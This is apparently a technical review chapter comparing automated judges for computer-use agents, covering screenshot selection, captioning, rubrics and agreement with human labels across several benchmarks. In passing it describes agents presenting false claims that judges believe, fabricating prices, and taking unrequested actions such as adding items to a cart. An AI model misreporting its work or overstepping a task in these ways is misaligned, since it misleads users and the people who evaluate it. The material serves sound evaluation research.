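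An agent can also do without the history of how it found something. Xiao and colleagues gave an agent the location of the faulty code in 100 tasks and left out the search. The agent solved 78 tasks, compared with 77 when it did the search itself, and used 30% fewer input tokens. Their system, TraceLite, therefore deletes earlier tool outputs once the agent starts editing code. Searching accounted for about 70% of tool calls in the runs they studied. If the agent had settled on the wrong file, this would delete the outputs that could show a judge why.

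## Which screenshots should the judge see?

A run of a hundred steps produces about a hundred screenshots, and often only a handful of them show whether the agent did what the user asked. A developer can give the judge every screenshot or have a model select the ones that seem relevant. With models from 2024 and 2025, judges that used selected screenshots agreed with people more often than judges that saw all of them. It's much less clear that selection helps newer models, because the studies that compare the two approaches also change the judge's instructions.

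### Every screenshot, or the last thirty

WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of tasks on live websites, came with a judge that many developers later reused. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The judge gets the agent's final answer and the screenshots, but not the full list of actions. If a run has too many screenshots, it gets only the last N (30 by default). On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched people's 85.3% of the time (a kappa of 0.70), about as often as people matched one another.

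WebVoyager's judge did worse on harder tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, noticed that many WebVoyager tasks require little navigation. A program that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. They built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, ran six agents on it and labelled every run by hand. WebVoyager's judge agreed with their labels 73.9% of the time when using GPT-4o and 78.7% when using o4-mini.

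Xue and colleagues give two reasons. A long run's screenshots overload the judge, and the judge believes false claims in the agent's final answer. They consider the second a primary cause. One agent, asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, listed cars in Wisconsin and California and presented them as nearby. Removing screenshots would not fix the second problem, though it might help the judge notice the page that contradicts the answer.

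### Scoring each screenshot for relevance

WebJudge, the judge that Xue and colleagues designed, leaves out the final answer and selects screenshots in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. If the task is to find used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 on a car website and list the most expensive first, these would include the make, the years and the sorting.
2. For each screenshot, a separate call describes the image and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps every screenshot that scores at least 3.
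3. The judge reads the task, the key points, the list of actions, the selected screenshots and the reasons for selecting them, and passes or fails the run.

In the Mercedes run, the agent set the years to 2001–2012. To notice this, the judge needs a screenshot that shows the filter, and the last screenshot may not show it.

Accounts of WebJudge differ on how many screenshots it can keep. Rosset and colleagues list a maximum of 5 in a table but write elsewhere that it ranks the top 30 to 50. Xue and colleagues specify the threshold of 3 and no maximum. If a run had 60 relevant screenshots, the final judge would see all 60 with no maximum, but only 5 with a maximum of 5. Anyone comparing a new judge with WebJudge should report which limit they used.

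The table shows how often three judges agreed with people on Online-Mind2Web. The averages cover the five agents that all three could judge. These include Operator, OpenAI's web agent from 2025, whose runs often exceed 100 screenshots.

| Screenshots the judge sees | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, Operator | o4-mini, average | o4-mini, Operator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last one only (Autonomous Evaluation) | 78.4% | 71.7% | 79.5% | 73.3% |
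| All (WebVoyager's judge) | 73.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| Selected (WebJudge) | 82.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 83.7% |

On average, a judge that saw only the last screenshot did slightly better than WebVoyager's judge, which saw all of them. On Operator's long runs it did 5 points worse, which fits the idea that the last screenshot shows less of what happened in a longer run. WebJudge did best in every column. But WebVoyager's judge doesn't see the agent's actions and the other two do, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the screenshots.

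Xue and colleagues also plot agreement against the number of steps in Operator's runs. As runs get longer, agreement falls markedly for the other two judges but stays relatively high for WebJudge, even at 80 steps. This is the most direct evidence that selecting screenshots helps with long runs. But Operator's failed runs were nearly twice as long as its successful ones, so the long runs contain more failures. A judge that passes too many failed runs, as WebVoyager's does, would lose agreement on long runs even if it read them as well as short ones.

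WebJudge also did well on the web runs in AgentRewardBench, where no judge had previously reached 70% precision. It reached 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini, but with o4-mini it recognized only 47.8% of the successful runs. With GPT-4o, it recognized 65% of the successes on WorkArena's basic office tasks and 46% on the combined tasks of WorkArena++, compared with 95% and 56% for the GPT-4o judge that read the text of the last page. A few well-chosen screenshots may be poorer evidence than the full text of one page, or WebJudge's instructions may be stricter. For instance, the judge must fail a run if the agent did not correctly apply the required filters.

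### Scoring each screenshot against each requirement

Choosing screenshots by a single relevance score can favour one part of the task. If an agent spends forty steps comparing flights and two booking a hotel, a short selection could contain only flight pages. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for web agents, avoids this by selecting screenshots separately for each rubric criterion.

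A model first writes the rubric from the task alone. The verifier then scores each screenshot against all the criteria, using one call per screenshot. The scores form a relevance matrix with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the k screenshots with the highest scores.

In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and then buy it on Amazon. The rubric has three criteria: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the point where the agent would need the user's permission to continue. These are the scores of ten of the screenshots for the first and last criteria:

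| Screenshot | Identify the face wash | Proceed with the purchase |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 13 | 0 | 10 |

The agent mostly worked through the requirements in order, so later criteria tend to have their high scores on later screenshots. If a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the verifier can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. If several screenshots tie, the verifier chooses the later ones because they probably show the current state.

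Suppose these ten screenshots were the whole run and k were 3. For the first criterion, the verifier keeps screenshots 9 and 8. Screenshots 3, 4, 5 and 6 tie for the remaining place, and the verifier keeps 6 because it is the latest. For the last criterion, it keeps screenshots 13 and 12. Screenshot 10 scores below 5 and comes before a screenshot that scores 10, so the verifier drops it and leaves the third place empty. This leaves five of the ten screenshots.

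A model then records what each selected screenshot shows about its criteria. In this run, it found that the agent had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", and took off a point. A judge reading only the agent's own text could not have caught the error.

The verifier scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's actions and text and once with the visual evidence. A difference between the two scores can expose a false claim. Finally, the verifier checks for unrequested side effects and decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

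#### What the selection costs

Rosset and colleagues give the number of model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots, three criteria and ten selected images:

| Stage | Calls |
|---|---:|
| Write the rubric, check it and score it from the actions | 3 |
| Score each screenshot | 47 |
| Examine the selected screenshots | 10 |
| Check the rubric's assumptions, rescore, look for side effects and decide the outcome | 4 |
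| Total | 64 |

The paper reports a total of 65 calls. The extra call may be an optional one, left out of the paper's sum, that settles criteria that apply only under some condition. The 47 scoring calls can run in parallel, so the delay is much shorter than if they ran one after another.

Selecting screenshots this way takes more reading than giving the judge all of them. The verifier reads all 47 once and the ten selected ones at least once more, while a judge that takes in everything in a single call reads 47. A smaller, cheaper model can do the scoring, and Rosset and colleagues suggest o4-mini. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for the same purpose, so WebJudge needs only two calls to a large model however long the run is. Selection always shortens the input for the final judgment, which helps if the full set exceeds an image limit or distracts the judge.

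Long rubrics reduce this benefit. The three-part business review from OSWorld-Pro has 13 subgoals. The verifier can select up to five screenshots for each subgoal, so it could select 65 in total, more than the 55 steps in an average run from that benchmark.

#### Evidence that no single screenshot contains

Rosset and colleagues want the verifier to miss no relevant screenshots. Scoring every screenshot helps, but the scores measure only how relevant each image is to the rubric on its own.

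In one run, the user asked for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. A rubric written before the run has no criterion for this unrequested action, so the screenshot of the cart could score zero for relevance on every criterion. The verifier therefore needs its separate check for side effects. A developer who copies only the relevance matrix would have a judge poorly suited to detecting harm.

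Some verdicts depend on what is missing from the whole run. One agent, asked to name the highest-ranked hockey team in the Western Conference, checked the Central Division but never opened the Pacific Division. To spot the omission, a judge has to know that no screenshot shows the Pacific standings. The verifier also treats a price as fabricated if it appears in no screenshot. If the only screenshot showing the price was dropped during selection, the verifier may wrongly conclude that the agent made it up.

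Some screenshots matter only in combination. Suppose one screen shows a total of $4,210 and a later report gives it as $4,120. Neither looks unusual alone, and scoring each separately won't reveal the conflict. The scoring model has to use the criterion to select both.

### Small selection errors multiply

Suppose a judge needs five particular screenshots to confirm that a run succeeded, and the selection keeps each one with a probability of 0.95. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five survive is

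0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A selector that keeps each needed screenshot 95% of the time will miss at least one of the five in 23% of these runs. With 13 screenshots, one for each subgoal of the business review, the chance of missing at least one rises to 49%. To keep all five in 90% of runs, the selector would have to keep each one about 98% of the time.

Repetition partly protects real runs from the selector's errors. If each fact appeared in two screenshots and the selector made independent errors on them, it would keep at least one screenshot from all five pairs 98.8% of the time. But two nearly identical screenshots will probably get similar scores, so a selector that drops one may well drop both.

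These errors hurt successful runs more than failed ones. A judge needs evidence for every requirement to pass a run, but a single screenshot of a wrong date is enough to fail it. A judge that treats missing evidence as failure will therefore reject many good runs if the screenshots are poorly selected. A low threshold for including screenshots makes sense because an unnecessary one usually does little harm, while a missing one can change the verdict. WebJudge's scoring instructions encourage this by telling the model not to dismiss partial information outright.

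### How well the Universal Verifier does

Rosset and colleagues tested the three designs on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of runs with human labels. All the runs come from Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent from 2025. Microsoft's own annotators labelled 140 of them, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The table shows agreement on whether the run achieved the user's goal, with false positive and false negative rates as FPR and FNR:

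| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 runs | FPR | FNR | Kappa, 106 runs | FPR | FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

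The Universal Verifier passes very few failed runs, which makes it attractive for choosing runs to train an agent on. But it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones, so it would understate how good an agent is. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's own judge put Fara-7B's success rate at 74.6% and the Universal Verifier put it at 37.9%, and the true rate is probably somewhere in between.

Much of the improvement in false positives comes from the newer model. Switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 alone cut its false positive rate on the 140 runs from 45% to 10%, while the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o still passed 36% of the failed runs. The Universal Verifier's design still seems to help overall. With GPT-4o, its kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge, and with o4-mini it was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge.

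We don't know how much of this is due to selecting screenshots. The Universal Verifier also has a detailed rubric, scores it twice and follows long instructions about which mistakes are serious. Rosset and colleagues credit the screenshot scoring in one place and the rubric, double scoring and structured final verdict in another. They also estimate, from experience, that better rubrics alone accounted for roughly half of the gain in kappa. In their experiments, they vary the model that writes or scores the rubric but never give the verifier all the screenshots instead of the selected ones.

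Results from the two older judges suggest that selecting screenshots for relevance may no longer help. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge, which doesn't select for relevance, had a higher kappa than WebJudge on both sets. This is weak evidence, because the gap on the 106 runs is small and the judges differ in other ways. A proper test would keep the Universal Verifier's rubric and instructions and change only the images: the top k for each criterion, the same number at even intervals, or the full set.

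The results also don't show whether the verifier handles long runs better. Rosset and colleagues write that judges restricted to a fixed subset of screenshots do systematically worse on long runs, but none of their tables separates long runs from short ones.

#### Labels that changed after the verdict

Both kappas for the Universal Verifier are probably too high. Its main designer developed it over 32 experiments, measuring agreement with people on the same 140 runs each time. Some of its rules may therefore fit quirks of those runs.

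The 106 runs have a different problem. The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output. They then read its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The 0.58 in the table uses their labels from after this second stage. Rosset and colleagues also report the agreement for both stages, from which one can work out the approximate counts:

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
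|---|---:|---:|
| Runs people considered successful | 29 | 17 |
| Of these, passed by the verifier | 11 | 11 |
| Runs people considered failed | 77 | 89 |
| Of these, passed by the verifier | 4 | 4 |
| False negative rate | 62% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

(The 0.58 and the false negative rate of 31% are averages over three runs of the verifier.)

Agreement rose because the annotators changed their judgments, while the verifier's verdicts stayed the same. Of the 34 individual judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure after the verifier reported a problem. Many of these changes look like real corrections. One annotator had passed a run that was supposed to find the cheapest used Porsche meeting certain conditions, then saw a cheaper one in the filtered results. But a confident explanation can also persuade people when it's wrong, and the annotators saw no competing explanation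 from the other judges.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this holds only for the later labels, which the verifier influenced. On the first, independent labels, two people had a kappa of 0.57 with each other, while the verifier had a kappa of 0.39 with their combined verdict. The later labels may well be more accurate, but they can't be used to test the verifier independently.

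### Every screenshot, one question at a time

A judge can also check each requirement separately while keeping all the screenshots. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip across several booking sites. Tasks average 6.1 rubric criteria each. For each criterion, the judge gets every action and screenshot from the run and decides only whether the agent met that criterion. The run passes if the agent met them all.

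The judge was a small, inexpensive model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026). Jang and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's on 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which averaged 81 steps per task across the benchmark. Its verdicts on whole runs reached a kappa of 0.85 and an accuracy of 92.6%. The published scores imply that it rejected 3% of the successful runs and passed about 13% of the failed ones. The Online-Mind2Web judge, which gives one verdict for the whole run, reached a kappa of 0.51. It rejected 30% of the successful runs and passed about 17% of the failed ones.

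So a small model can use roughly eighty screenshots well if it has a narrow question to answer. This weakens the case for selecting screenshots, which usually rests on the claim that a judge can't find the relevant one among so many. OSWorld-Pro provides similar evidence for large models, as GPT-5.6-Sol judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly from complete runs in a single call.

Still, the gain over the Online-Mind2Web judge doesn't show that giving a judge all the screenshots is better than giving it a selection, because the Odysseys judge also had a human-checked rubric that explained how to verify each criterion. The annotators rated the same criteria, which may have made their labels agree more with the judge's verdicts. Giving the Online-Mind2Web judge the same rubric, or the Odysseys judge a selection of screenshots, would separate the effect of the rubric from that of the screenshots.

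With 81 screenshots and 6.1 criteria, a judge that rereads every screenshot for each criterion takes in nearly 500 images per run. The Universal Verifier would score the 81 once and then examine at most about 30 again, assuming five per criterion. Providers that charge less for repeated input could narrow the cost difference, but a developer who judges thousands of runs might still prefer to select screenshots.

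### Number and size on phone screens

The 931 phone-agent runs collected by Wang, Gu and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because one of their judges keeps the same instructions while the screenshots change. This simple judge gets the task, the actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, each shrunk to at most 600 pixels on its longer side. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same judge when it sees only the last screenshot:

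| Judge's model | Last screenshot | Up to 48 screenshots |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V (2025) | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 80.5% | 86.0% |

The earlier screenshots helped all four models, though the last screenshot alone was enough for a correct verdict in more than 80% of runs. Phone tasks are short, and many end on a screen that shows the result.

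Wang, Gu and colleagues also looked at whether a judge should get a few sharp images or many blurred ones. Each row below allows the same total number of pixels:

| Most screenshots per run | Pixels in each | Qwen2.5-VL 72B (2025) | GPT-5-mini |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | all | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| 12 | 1/4 | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.5% | 86.7% |

Both models did best with a number of screenshots in the middle of the range. Three screenshots probably miss some of the evidence, and at 1/64 of the original pixels a judge can no longer read small text. The last row is weak evidence about very large numbers of screenshots, because hardly any of these runs have more than 48. Raising the limit to 192 rarely added images and mostly made the existing ones blurrier. A desktop screen full of spreadsheet cells would also become hard to read much sooner when shrunk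 than a phone screen with a few large buttons.

On the same runs, WebJudge with GPT-5-mini and instructions adapted to phones was right 87.6% of the time, 3.1 points below the simple judge, and used 20 times as many tokens (70,700 per run against 3,500). The version with the small trained model was right on only 76.3% of these phone runs, although it had agreed with people on 87.0% of web runs. A selector trained on one kind of screen may therefore need retraining for another.

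WebJudge's most common error was rejecting successful runs. Its accuracy and its precision of 92.2% imply that it recognized about 84% of the successful phone runs, while the simple judge recognized 95.1%. It also rejected many successful runs in AgentRewardBench and, in the form Jang and colleagues used, in Odysseys. Selection that drops necessary screenshots would produce this pattern, but so would strict instructions. A developer who sees it should therefore check whether the screenshots selected from the rejected runs included the ones needed to judge them.

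A judge can have the right screenshot and still not use it. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined 48 runs in which at least four of five other judges, all using GPT-5-mini, gave the wrong verdict. In 12 of them, the judges relied too much on the last screen. One agent had created the requested folder and then moved to another location, and the judges failed the run because the folder was no longer in view. Only two of the five judges are limited to the last screenshot, so in each run at least two judges with earlier evidence must also have been wrong.

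In seven other runs, the agent succeeded but no screenshot showed it. In one of them, the agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu and never opened the queue. Choosing different screenshots could not have helped, so the judge would have had to infer success from the list of actions or inspect the phone.

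## Can captions replace screenshots?

A developer can replace all of an agent's screenshots with captions written by a model, instead of choosing which screenshots to keep. Short captions take far fewer tokens, so even a very long run can fit into one call. Captions can help a lot if the judge reads long series of images badly, but in one direct comparison a stronger model gained almost nothing from them. The judge also can't check a caption against the screen, and captions often leave out visual details that matter.

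### Early captioning judges

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, compared two kinds of judge for agents that use websites and phones. One received the screenshot itself. The other was a text-only model that judged from the task, the agent's actions and a detailed description of the screenshot written by a small vision model, Qwen-VL-chat. The small model's descriptions were poor at first, so Pan and colleagues trained it on 1,263 screenshots paired with descriptions that GPT-4V (2023) drafted and the researchers corrected.

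This table shows how often each judge was right:

| Judge | Websites | Android phones |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V, from the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, from the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Mixtral, from captions | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4, from captions | 82.1% | 89.8% |

Captions worked about as well as giving GPT-4V the screenshot itself, but the judge got only the last screenshot or its caption, so these tests don't tell us much about long runs. The website scores are also less impressive than they look. The agent succeeded at only about 16% of those tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been right about 84% of the time.

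Pan and colleagues traced about 10% of the captioning judges' errors to important information missing from the caption. Faulty reasoning caused at least half.

*AutoEval* (Sun, Hua and Xia, 2025) extended the idea to whole runs on phones. A captioner describes every screenshot, and a text model reads the descriptions one at a time. The text model checks off expected states, such as "the search page is visible", and keeps a memory of important information, so no call has to take in the full run. The system's verdicts matched human verdicts 94.35% of the time.

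### CRATE's notes on each step

CRATE, the method in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, judges phone agents in two stages:

1. For each step, a vision model gets the task, the screen before the action and the action itself. It writes down the visible clues that bear on the task and the effect of the action.
2. A final call reads the task, all the notes and the last screenshot. It lists every condition in the task and looks for direct evidence that the agent met it. If any condition is unmet or unclear, the run fails.

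In symbols, the first stage turns the screen sᵢ₋₁, the action aᵢ and the task I into clues cᵢ and an effect eᵢ. The verdict o depends on all of these notes and the final screen sₙ:

(cᵢ, eᵢ) = VLM(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, I)

o = VLM((c₁, e₁), …, (cₙ, eₙ), I, sₙ)

No note depends on another, so all the first-stage calls can run in parallel.

One task required the agent to open two articles. CRATE's notes showed that it had opened only one, and the final call marked the run as a failure. A judge that worked directly from the screenshots passed it. Counting is probably easier when each step is a line or two of text.

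#### Guessing what an action did

The model that describes a step never sees the screen that followed. CRATE's developers argue that a vision model can work out an action's effect from the earlier screen, which saves it from reading a second image. The prompt forbids guessing, but the screen before a tap can't show whether the tap worked. If an agent taps "Save" and the app ignores it, the note may still record that the agent saved the form.

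The other notes offer some protection. The next one describes the next screen, so it would probably include any error message. A silent failure is more dangerous because the next screen may look normal. The judge would then have to notice that a confirmation is missing, and the note may not record its absence.

#### Results against two other judges

CRATE's developers tested it on 116 runs from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that uses open-source Android apps, and on 62 runs on a real phone. They compared it with the judges from two other phone benchmarks. The *SPA-Bench* (2024) judge reads the screenshots and actions together. *A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers several methods, including one that looks only at the final state and one that moves a window along the run and ticks off "essential states".

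The table gives F1 for each judge with two models:

| Judge | AndroidWorld, Qwen2.5-VL 72B | AndroidWorld, GPT-4o | Real phone, Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Real phone, GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SPA-Bench | 0.623 | 0.750 | 0.623 | 0.712 |
| A3, final state | 0.773 | 0.667 | 0.756 | 0.682 |
| A3, moving window | 0.638 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.643 |
| CRATE | 0.833 | 0.756 | 0.815 | 0.760 |

CRATE did best in every column, but some of its leads are only a few runs. The published AndroidWorld accuracies are consistent with a total of 114 runs, not 116. Out of 114, CRATE with Qwen2.5-VL was right on 106 runs and A3's final-state judge on 104. With GPT-4o, CRATE was right on 103 and SPA-Bench's judge on 100. In the GPT-4o comparison, CRATE recognized fewer of the successful runs (17 against 21) but was more accurate overall because it passed fewer failed ones.

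The comparison may also understate how well SPA-Bench's judge can perform. In the original version, people list key components that should appear on the screen for each task, and a program rejects runs that don't contain them. CRATE's developers ran both rival methods without human help. In their test, SPA-Bench's judge erred mainly by passing failed runs, which the original filter is meant to prevent. In SPA-Bench's own tests on single-app tasks, the judge reached an F1 of 0.926 in English and 0.884 in Chinese.

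#### Notes against raw screenshots

A more useful experiment keeps CRATE's final instructions and changes only what the judge reads. It covers the 62 real-phone runs, of which 24 succeeded and 38 failed. These counts follow from the published precision and recall:

| What the final call reads | Qwen2.5-VL: successes passed | Qwen2.5-VL: failures passed | GPT-4o: successes passed | GPT-4o: failures passed |
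|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Notes and last screenshot | 22 of 24 | 8 of 38 | 19 of 24 | 7 of 38 |
| All screenshots and actions | 24 of 24 | 26 of 38 | 19 of 24 | 8 of 38 |
| Last screenshot only | 15 of 24 | 2 of 38 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 38 |

Given all the screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL passed 50 of the 62 runs, including most of those that had failed. Replacing the screenshots with notes corrected much of this error. For GPT-4o, the same change altered the totals by one run. Newer models read long series of screenshots much better than either model, so they may gain little from notes like CRATE's.

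Shrinking the screenshots instead of captioning them might also have helped Qwen2.5-VL here. The same model did well with shrunken screenshots on Wang, Gu and colleagues' phone runs.

### Describing the change between two screens

A captioner that sees the screens before and after an action doesn't have to guess what the action did. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) has a model describe the change between two consecutive screenshots in one sentence or phrase. The judge then compares these descriptions with a list of checkpoints.

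Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, give the captioner more help. It gets the action, the screen before it with a marker where the agent clicked, the screen three seconds later, and an enlarged view of the area around the pointer. It lists what changed, and is told never to assume an action worked without clear evidence. These lists and the first and last screenshots make up a "behavior narrative". The judge reads the narratives of several attempts at the same task and picks the best attempt.

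To test the narratives, they had an agent using GPT-5-mini make ten attempts at each of 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. The table shows how often the judge's chosen attempt succeeded:

| What the judge reads about each attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Nothing (the agent's usual success rate) | 49.8% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |
| Screenshots | 56.0% |
| A caption of each screenshot | 56.8% |
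| Behavior narratives | 60.2% |

Narratives beat plain captions by 3.4 points, or about 12 tasks, probably because a judge reading plain captions has to find the changes itself by comparing each description with the next. The gap between narratives and screenshots is harder to interpret because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave the judge only 50 screenshots in total, five per attempt, to fit ten attempts into one call. So their result doesn't show that narratives are better than a full set of screenshots.

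#### Where the narratives went wrong

In a similar experiment with GPT-5 as the agent's model, 159 tasks had both successful and failed attempts. People found that the judge chose wrongly in 12 of them, and eight of those errors came from false statements in the narratives. In one, a user wanted the colors in a photo to be more vibrant. The agent set the vibrance to −17.0, but the captioner missed the minus sign and wrote 17.0. Enlarging the image did little to prevent such mistakes.

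The other four involved work the agent did by running code. An agent that finishes a task in one block of code produces a very short narrative, and the judge tended to prefer attempts with many plausible-sounding screen actions. For example, in one task the agent had to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". One attempt did this in code, checked the result and stopped. In another, the agent wrongly concluded that its code had failed and started again by hand, and the judge chose that attempt. A judge that reads captions should probably also get the code and its output, since screen descriptions can leave out almost all of this work.

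#### Which model should be the stronger one?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also varied the models that write and read the narratives. The agent used a small open model, Qwen3-VL 30B (2025), and succeeded in 33.3% of its attempts on average.

| Captioner | Judge | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---:|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Qwen3-VL 30B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL 30B | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | GPT-5 | 49.4% |
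| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% |

Switching to the stronger judge added 7 to 9 points, compared with 2 to 4 for the stronger captioner. So a developer who can afford only one strong model should probably use it as the judge, at least if the judge also gets the first and last screenshots, as it did here.

Captioning doesn't reduce the number of images models have to read. CRATE reads each screenshot once, and behavior narratives require reading most of them twice. With GPT-5, writing the narratives cost an average of $0.11 per task (apparently for one attempt), and comparing ten attempts cost $0.03. A single attempt by the agent cost $0.72.

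### Extracting evidence before judging it

Captions can also stop a judge from relying on what it already knows. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether web agents base their answers on what they saw. In one run, a user with no technical background wanted a data analytics certificate on Coursera that starts from the basics. The agent never left the home page, but it recommended Google's certificate and described the curriculum in detail. The page showed that the certificate existed, but not what it taught or whether it suited beginners. A judge that already knows the certificate might find the answer good.

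EVIDENT's judge works in three steps:

1. A vision model copies the visible text from each screenshot and lists visual cues such as icons, badges, product photos and selected options. It must not judge whether the agent succeeded.
2. A model splits the agent's answer into claims and matches each claim to the extracted evidence. It does the same for a list of facts that people decided the agent had to check.
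3. A model decides whether the answer completes the task, whether the agent saw the required evidence, and whether that evidence supports the main claims. For the last two questions, it may use only the extracted evidence.

In the Coursera run, the second step wrongly accepted the certificate's title as proof of what the curriculum covered. Nam and colleagues corrected this themselves in their published example. Separating the steps makes such a mistake easier to find, but doesn't prevent it.

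People labelled 126 runs using four categories: failure, success without the required evidence, success with unsupported claims, and fully supported success. With Qwen3-VL 235B (2025), the judge gave the same label on 115 of them (91.3%), for a kappa of 0.86. Nam and colleagues then kept the model and the runs the same and gave the judge images instead of extracted text:

| What the judge reads | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
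|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extracted evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, shrunk | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus text from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

These gains are much larger than those GPT-4o got from CRATE's notes. Run length can explain only part of them, because extraction was already 17 points ahead on the shortest runs. Shrinking the screenshots may have made small print unreadable, and a judge that gets eight screenshots at a time can't easily connect a claim with evidence from elsewhere in the run. None of the alternatives gave the judge every screenshot at full size, so the experiment doesn't show whether extraction would beat that approach.

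Nam and colleagues also had three annotators check all 27 of one agent's runs that the judge had labelled as successes lacking the required evidence. All three agreed with the label in 25 cases. The judge was therefore rarely wrong when it reported missing evidence for this agent, but this check doesn't measure how often the judge failed to report missing evidence.

### What captions leave out

Captions lose some of the information in an image. In *VQA* (2015), people who answered questions from a human-written caption were much less accurate than people who could see the image. *CaptionQA* (2025) had models answer the same multiple-choice questions from images and from captions. With captions, scores fell by 9.2% to 16.4% for strong proprietary models and by about 11% to 32.4% for open models. The images weren't from agents' runs, so the drop could be quite different for a judge reading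 captions of screenshots.

A model's ability to read images is also a poor guide to how well it writes captions. In CaptionQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision 7B, a small open model, scored within 1.1% of each other when they answered questions from the images, but 17.2% apart when the questions were answered from their captions. A developer should therefore test a captioner by having a judge answer questions from its captions.

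Captions can easily lose exact figures and spelling, and a single character can change the verdict, as with the missing minus sign. The Universal Verifier caught the misspelled brand name "Caron" by looking at the screenshot, but a captioner might have silently corrected it. Under EVIDENT's extraction prompt, if a common Korean product term looks slightly garbled, the model should write the most plausible reading and note its uncertainty. This helps with blurry text, but it could also correct a typo the agent made.

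Captions can also leave out which options are selected and how the page is laid out. If a caption lists "Price, Brand and Year" as filters, the judge doesn't know which ones the agent applied. In one EVIDENT task, the user wants Nike sneakers from an eBay listing with an authenticity badge. If the caption mentions the badge but not the listing it belongs to, the judge can't tell whether the agent picked the right listing. EVIDENT's extraction prompt therefore requires the location of each visual cue and any selected, disabled or highlighted states.

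Even with a detailed prompt, the extracted evidence can leave out visual details that the judge needs. In another EVIDENT run, the agent recommended a piece of furniture partly for its round tabletop and slim legs. Both were visible in the product photo, and the human annotator accepted the answer as fully supported. But the extracted evidence didn't mention the tabletop or the legs, and all three judge models that Nam and colleagues tried gave the wrong verdict as a result. The model that extracted the evidence was prompted to prioritize copying text over describing images, which may be why it left them out. On tasks that depend on visual cues, the main judge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 92.9% and 95.2% on the other two kinds of task.

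### Should the captioner know the task?

Most of these systems don't give the captioner the task:

| System | What the captioner gets | Does its prompt include the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | a screenshot | no |
| Sun and colleagues | a screenshot | no |
| CRATE | the screen before the action, and the action | yes |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | the screens before and after, and the action | no |
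| *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* | the screens before and after | no |
| Nam and colleagues | screenshots | no |

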